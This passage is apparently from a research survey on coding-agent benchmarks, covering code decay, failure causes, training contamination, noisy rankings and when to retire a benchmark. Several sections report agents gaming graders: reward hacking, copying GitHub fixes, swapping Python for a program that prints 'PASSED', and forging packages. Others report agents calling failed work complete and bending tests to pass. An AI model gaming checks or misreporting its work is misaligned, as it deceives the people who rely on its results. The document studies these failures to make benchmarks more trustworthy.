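A benchmark can also let the agent make the design decisions and then measure what happens to the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts each problem with an empty workspace and extends its own program at every checkpoint as the requirements grow. The instructions leave the internal structure to the agent, so it can't copy the design from a list of function signatures.

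None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Strict scoring reruns all earlier tests at each checkpoint, so one unrepaired fault can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the designs were bad.

Orlanski and colleagues measured design separately from test results. *Verbosity* measures how much of the code is redundant or duplicated, and *erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few very complicated functions. If an agent handles each new requirement by adding another branch to the same long function, erosion rises even if every test passes.

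According to Peng and colleagues, erosion rose in 77% of SlopCodeBench runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories and found it 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. The human projects got worse less often and by less over time.

This is better evidence of local work than patch size or file count, because an agent that never reconsidered the design would add each new branch where the last one went. But the human projects were different programs, written under different conditions, and their maintainers had time to tidy up between features. An agent might also tidy up if asked.

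It is also unclear how much the decay hurts later work. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents did almost as well on working code that an agent had written as on the developers' own code. A direct test would have an engineer clean up a working but eroded program without changing its behaviour, then compare how often the agent passes the next checkpoint from each version. A higher pass rate from the clean version would show that the decay matters for later work.

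### How long runs fail

Running out of time causes few of the failures on long runs in Multi-step SWE, where only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues had a sample of 2,157 final reports labelled to see how the agents explained themselves. The table gives the results for failed steps.

| What the agent did at the end | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reported the work complete and named no problem | 52% |
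| Named a failing check or missing feature, but stopped anyway | 26% |
| Left no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents that knew about a problem but stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. An agent's report that a step is complete is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Steps that agents reported as complete without naming a problem still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since the steps it reported this way failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps.

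Timeouts were much more common in SWE-Marathon, where Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures from about half of the tasks. It gave these main causes:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

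GPT-5.5 also reviewed all 526 failures for signs of inadequate checking and found them in 524. Desai and colleagues infer that better local testing could plausibly have exposed nearly all the defects. But a sign present in nearly every failure can't explain why runs failed in different ways, and almost any failed submission contains a defect that some further test would have caught. The figure would be more informative if GPT-5.5 had also reviewed successful runs for the same signs, without being given the results.

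### Misunderstanding or poor checking

An agent that submits broken work may have misunderstood the system, or it may have made an ordinary mistake and failed to check for it. It is often hard to tell which from the logs, because an agent that misreads a requirement usually repeats the misreading in its tests. When Li and colleagues asked agents to write tests that reproduce an issue, only 20.5% of the results covered the issue fully, and 55.5% missed some cases.

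Some runs of Multi-step SWE suggest that good checking can make up for limited understanding. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded Guice, a Java library, without being asked. The upgrade changed where the application sent two kinds of web request, and the step failed. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the new application's behaviour with the original's, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade. Neither agent had foreseen the effect on another part of the system, but the successful one found it with a broad comparison that didn't require knowing where to look.

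Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern on a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In a passing run, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failing run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its work against only one other implementation.

In other runs, the agent had evidence of an error but dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's test output showed an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. The agent kept the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to pass a test it had written itself, although the official specification in its workspace gave the right order. More testing would not have helped in either case, because the agents relied on the wrong source.

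These are only a few runs, chosen for their clarity, but they suggest that "weak checking" combines at least two problems: failing to look for evidence and failing to act on it. An agent that reasons well about whole systems could still have either problem, so a low score on Multi-step SWE or SWE-Marathon is only weak evidence of poor system-level reasoning. A high score would be stronger evidence of good system-level reasoning, although an agent could also earn one by making local fixes and testing them exhaustively.

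### FrontierCode's test of mergeability

FrontierCode tries to catch the kinds of patches that METR's maintainers rejected. For each task, a maintainer of the project writes down what a change must satisfy before they would merge it. Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

| What FrontierCode checks | Method |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
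| Damage to existing code | Commands that must run without errors |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the agent may change |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria |

In one small task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. The function adds a prefix and sends the message to standard error, the stream programs use to report problems. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output is correct, so a behavioural test would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings will go there. The maintainer made correct use of the function a blocking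 criterion, so the patch scores zero.

The right edit here is a few lines long, but choosing it requires knowing why the function exists. That fits the definition of system-level reasoning, though another reviewer might call the choice a matter of style. SWE Refactor Bench likewise checks the source code because behaviour alone can't show whether a migration has happened.

FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026. Cognition added tasks, including security patches and performance work, from more repositories and set stricter criteria for correctness and design. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. The table shows scores at launch.

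| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

All six models were within 8 points of each other on the old version but span nearly 22 points on the new one. The wider spread could mean the top two models are better at reasoning across a larger codebase. It could also come from the stricter criteria or the new kinds of task, because Cognition changed all of these at once. Regrading old solutions under the new criteria would show how much the criteria alone contribute.

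A FrontierCode score also combines failures for wrong behaviour, excessive scope and poor style, so it has the same ambiguity as METR's rejections. Cognition could reduce this ambiguity by publishing how often each kind of blocking criterion causes a failure. Each task is still a single request, so an agent never has to build later changes on its own design.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

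Peng and colleagues propose a two-by-two design that varies dependency depth and the difficulty of the individual stages separately. Their four conditions are:

| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Independent repairs with tests that point to the fault | Independent repairs with ambiguous failures or security constraints |
| **Deep** | A migration with clear steps and strong checks along the way | A migration across modules with little feedback and difficult recovery |

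The shallow and deep tasks in each column must have the same number of stages, and the agent must succeed at those stages equally often when it attempts them separately. The builder has to measure that success rate for the agent being tested, because a stage that looks easy to a person may be hard for a model.

Suppose each task has four stages, and the agent passes 95% of the easier stages and 80% of the harder ones. If only ordinary errors matter, it should complete about 81% of the tasks with easier stages and 41% of those with harder stages, whether the tasks are shallow or deep. If the deep tasks score well below the shallow ones, dependence between stages is causing extra failures. If only the deep tasks with harder stages fall short, the agent can probably follow a chain of dependencies as long as it gets regular feedback.

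A large effect can be detected with few tasks. With one run per task, about 27 tasks per condition would usually be enough to distinguish 41% from 10%, while distinguishing 41% from 25% would take about 130 per condition.

Some runs should start from working agent-written code, since the developers' code reveals their design. Peng and colleagues also suggest running each task both with its stages listed and with only the final goal. An agent that succeeds only when it has the list can carry out the stages but can't work out what they are.

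Dependency depth covers only part of the definition of system-level reasoning, since a single edit can also depend on a fact in another component. A second experiment could vary where that fact is stated. In the invoice example, the builder would make two copies of the repository that need the same edit and use the same tests. One copy would state the unit beside the line to be changed, and the other would state it only in the networking module. The difference in success rates would show how much more often the agent fails when the unit is only in the networking module. The logs would show whether the agent misread the module or never opened it.

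To separate misunderstanding from poor checking, a builder could save each failed run at the moment the agent submits its work, then continue it with one of three hints:

| Hint | What a successful repair would suggest |
|---|---|
| A notice that verification failed | The agent could have found the fault by checking again |
| The output of the failing test | It could fix the fault once it saw the symptom |
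| The missing fact about the other component | It lacked knowledge of the system |

Cuadron and Gupta found that the first hint helped agents complete more chains. The other two would show what was missing in the remaining failures. The builder should continue several copies of each run and give each copy only one hint, because an agent that has seen the failing test may work out the missing fact from it.

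## Keeping a benchmark informative after release

Experiments like these show what a benchmark measures when they are run, but its scores can lose that meaning within months, even if the tasks stay the same. Models may learn the tasks in training, the best scores may get too close to the error ceiling to rank the top models, or agents may find ways to pass the grader without solving the tasks.

| What went wrong | Sign | Test |
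|---|---|---|
| Models have seen the tasks | They mention details that the task doesn't contain | Change a requirement and see whether the model follows the old one |
| Top scores have reached the error ceiling | Leading models differ by less than the grader's errors | Compare the leaders task by task, before and after correcting verdicts |
| Agents get past the grader | Scores fall when the builder closes a loophole | Cut off the network and regrade each patch in a clean container |

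A builder needs to check separately whether a task's tests are strong enough and whether its solution appeared in training. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a new task can have weak tests, and a well-tested task can have a solution that appeared in training.

### Models that know the hidden tests

The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows runs of up to eight hours, according to *Partial Routing* (2026). One of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

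That could be ordinary musical knowledge. But while solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the study this one replicates, researchers also edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule, whereas a model relying on general knowledge should have followed the new instruction.

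Altered tasks can reveal less obvious dependence on the originals. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates their solutions and tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder. Testing a model that predates DeepSWE on both versions would show how much.

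Even a real drop in score doesn't prove that the test items leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leaks from practice on similar tasks, which could also make a model rigid. A model following a hidden rule it couldn't have inferred is much stronger evidence of a leak.

### Rankings that stop working before the tasks run out

In September 2026, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of one another. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared all 45 pairs and found no significant difference in any of them. Its method would usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, which is larger than any gap among the ten. Together the agents had solved 91% of the tasks, so some remained unsolved.

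Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. The rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 points, while the scores of neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Counting the rejected patches as failures reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Removing a similar share of passes at random reversed just as many, so the order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise.

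A higher pass mark doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more informative. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the ten best newer models tied when the pass mark was the median human's score. Raising it to the winner's score split them into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task. Giving graded credit for better results separated the newer models into three groups, and at least some older models near the bottom scored above zero.

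Graded credit needs a measurable quantity, such as speed. Dong and colleagues found a suitable one in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, but in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled. Speed measurements can also be unreliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that when the official solutions for GSO, a code-optimisation benchmark, were checked on four types of machine, they met the benchmark's validity rules in every replay for only 39 of 102 tasks.

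### Graders that stronger agents can beat

Scale AI and Reflection AI rebuilt SWE-bench Pro's public set after agents had found several loopholes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

The old grader also ran in the container that the agent had used. A script could replace Python with a program that printed "PASSED" and get full credit without editing any source code. With the network closed, some agents forged software packages they couldn't download. Dan and colleagues now apply the patch to a fresh container and grade it there, so changes the agent made outside the patch don't affect the grade. They still have to check the patches themselves for forgeries.

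### Fresh tasks and held-out tasks

The SWE-rebench team continuously collects tasks dated after models' training cutoffs. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks in monthly sets. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse on these fresh tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but the two sets contain different tasks, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. A better test would check whether only models trained after the older tasks came out do unusually well on them.

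Monthly sets are also small. In Badertdinov and colleagues' February 2026 round of 57 tasks, the six best models scored between 60.9% and 65.3%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. New long task sequences would accumulate even more slowly, because a project must first produce months of connected work. Someone also has to keep collecting new tasks. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems, covers July to September 2025.

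A private set avoids the wait. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public tasks. But task scores vary so much that Claude Opus 5.5 would need a gap of about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The public tasks could also simply be easier, and comparing its gap with other models' gaps would help distinguish that from training exposure.

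Private tasks can leak too, because testing a hosted model sends the task instructions to the company that hosts it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, therefore has public questions, a private test, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the private test if it leaks. A coding benchmark could also keep a reserve, although expert-written tasks are expensive to leave unused.

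### Corrections and new versions

Correcting a benchmark helps when its tasks or graders are faulty. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Twelve of them had broken because a package, website or other outside resource changed. *Benchmarks as Software* found that the repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points and moved agents by up to three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same. It recommends numbered releases with a public record of every change.

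The harness needs a version number as well. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart.

Repairing tasks can take much less time than writing new ones. For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. FrontierCode's maintainers would write only about ten tasks in 404 hours. When the engineers changed an instruction, another engineer implemented it without seeing the original task or the reference solution, and they kept the change only if that implementation passed. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Many of the repairs affected only grading files, so the number of repaired tasks doesn't show how many had rejected correct work.

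Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Clearer instructions and fairer grading explain part of the high score. But the fixes were public before the models were trained, so the models may have learned them in training, and repairing the tasks doesn't undo that.

Pipelines can keep a benchmark informative by replacing old tasks. *BenchMeUp* (2026) builds software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification, and each task takes about 36 minutes and costs about 79 cents on average. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes plans for periodic new versions and the option of adding canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that reveal whether a later training crawl collected the tasks. Neither new tasks nor canary strings prevent a model from learning the public code on which a task is based.

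### When training and testing use the same pipeline

A new batch of tasks may still resemble those a model was trained on. Developers train models on tasks from pipelines like those that build benchmarks, so a model can practise on the same kinds of instructions and graders without seeing a test item.

Standard leak checks can find copied text or code, but they mostly miss training tasks that share only a benchmark's format, because two tasks can have the same format with no words in common. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports such checks on the tasks used to further train an existing Nvidia model. None of the software-engineering tasks shared a repository with any of three SWE benchmarks. The training text shared a run of 13 words with 6.6% of the items in SWE-bench Verified and 1.0% of those in SWE-bench Pro V2.

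Training tasks can closely resemble the benchmark used for testing. *AutoMaster* (2026), for example, trains on generated terminal tasks before testing on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and on generated software tasks before testing on Doc2Repo. This is sensible preparation for a particular kind of work, but a higher score afterwards doesn't show how well the skill carries over to other kinds.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) provides better evidence on transfer. It trained copies of one Qwen model on runs from different task collections, then tested them all in the same harness. The table shows results for three of the collections.

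| Training tasks | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 22.6% | 59.4% | 31.5% |
| SWE-rebench | 23.1% | 68.8% | 29.2% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 24.0% | 62.4% | 33.7% |

Training on one of these collections of mostly short tasks rather than another made a difference on SWE-bench Verified but almost none on NL2Repo-Bench, where agents build whole libraries. Training on the researchers' own RepoFactory environments raised the NL2Repo-Bench score to 46.4%. The model trained on them also did best on the other four benchmarks, so practice with one format probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though it could explain why the gain on NL2Repo-Bench was so large.

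Other evidence is mixed on whether gains on one set of tasks carry over to others. *TransHarness* (2026) improved agents' harnesses, the software around the model, without changing the model itself. The tasks it used shared no repositories with DeepSWE and had a different mix of work, yet scores on DeepSWE rose by as much as 7.9 points. Evtikhiev, writing for the software company JetBrains, reports that models improved dramatically on the tasks used to train them, but often not on other benchmarks or even on slightly different tasks in the same codebase.

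Training with graders may also leave habits that show up in a model's reasoning. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that the model often reasoned about a "grader" on biology tasks, even when there wasn't one. This suggests that the model had learned to treat tasks as tests, but it isn't evidence that the habit raised its scores.

A builder could measure the effect of format by training two copies of a model on the same amount of work from the same repositories, giving one copy tasks in the benchmark's format and the other tasks with different instructions and graders. Both copies would then attempt the benchmark and a set of hand-written tasks. If the first copy did better only on the benchmark, its advantage would come from the format.

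### How quickly scores rise

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best model had reached 80.9% by early 2026. Ganhotra reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copied fixes and memorised solutions probably account for some of that rise, but the 99.4% score on version 2, with the network closed, leaves little doubt that the public set can no longer separate the best models.

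DeepSWE has lasted little longer as a way to rank the leading models. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026. By early October, four models scored within a point of one another, at about 72%. In November, a DeepSeek model with a tuned harness scored 76.4% on DeepSWE and 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The limited record for much longer tasks consists mainly of ProgramBench's first solved program and the MirrorCode developers' estimate that the best score nearly doubled in a year. Model developers also keep changing which benchmarks they report. Across 57 flagship model announcements, Dong and colleagues could compare only a third of the agent results with those of the same company's previous model.

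### Audit trails and secrecy

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. The trail should include the second score, leakage checks and list of hidden requirements already mentioned, and explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed and how much uncertainty remains. When OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified and Pro, it fell short of this standard because it published its findings without labels for individual tasks.

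The proposal also covers companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't explain what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point rise reflects better engineering, practice on similar tasks or faulty tests.

Publishing everything about a live task, including its hidden requirements, gives future models part of the answer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the overall fault rates and a few example tasks, and let independent auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The builder can then publish each private task, with its runs and verdicts, when it retires the task. Vrdoljak and colleagues already plan to retire their public tasks periodically.

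Audits are also fallible. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two researchers independently made the same 117 judgements about possible leaks and agreed on only 90 before discussing them. An audit trail should therefore include disagreements as well as final labels.

### A rule for retiring a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists several reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, memorisation, high error rates and tasks that no longer matter. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) adds that a high score can simply mean models have mastered the work. The decision to retire a benchmark should therefore depend on what people use its score for.

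Before release, a builder should choose the smallest difference that would matter to users, such as 5 points, and include enough tasks to detect it. After each major model release, the builder can apply this rule:

1. **Withdraw a model's score** if altered or held-out tasks show that exposure has raised it by more than the chosen difference.
2. **Suspend the ranking** if grader errors or exploits could change the gaps between leading models by more than that difference. Resume it only after repairing the tasks and regrading the runs.
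3. **Stop ranking the leading models** if the five best are still within that difference after the repairs. Run the old benchmark and its replacement on several of the same models first, so that people can relate the scores.

If ranking the leaders requires a 5-point spread among the top five systems, SWE-bench Pro V2 should no longer be used for that purpose, because its top five are within 3.8 points. It is still useful for comparing cheaper models and catching faults in new versions of an agent, since Claude Opus 5 failed 4 tasks and GLM-5.3, in fifth place, failed 28. ExpertCrowd-SWE should stay in use because its first and fifth models are almost 34 points apart, even though its top two are tied.
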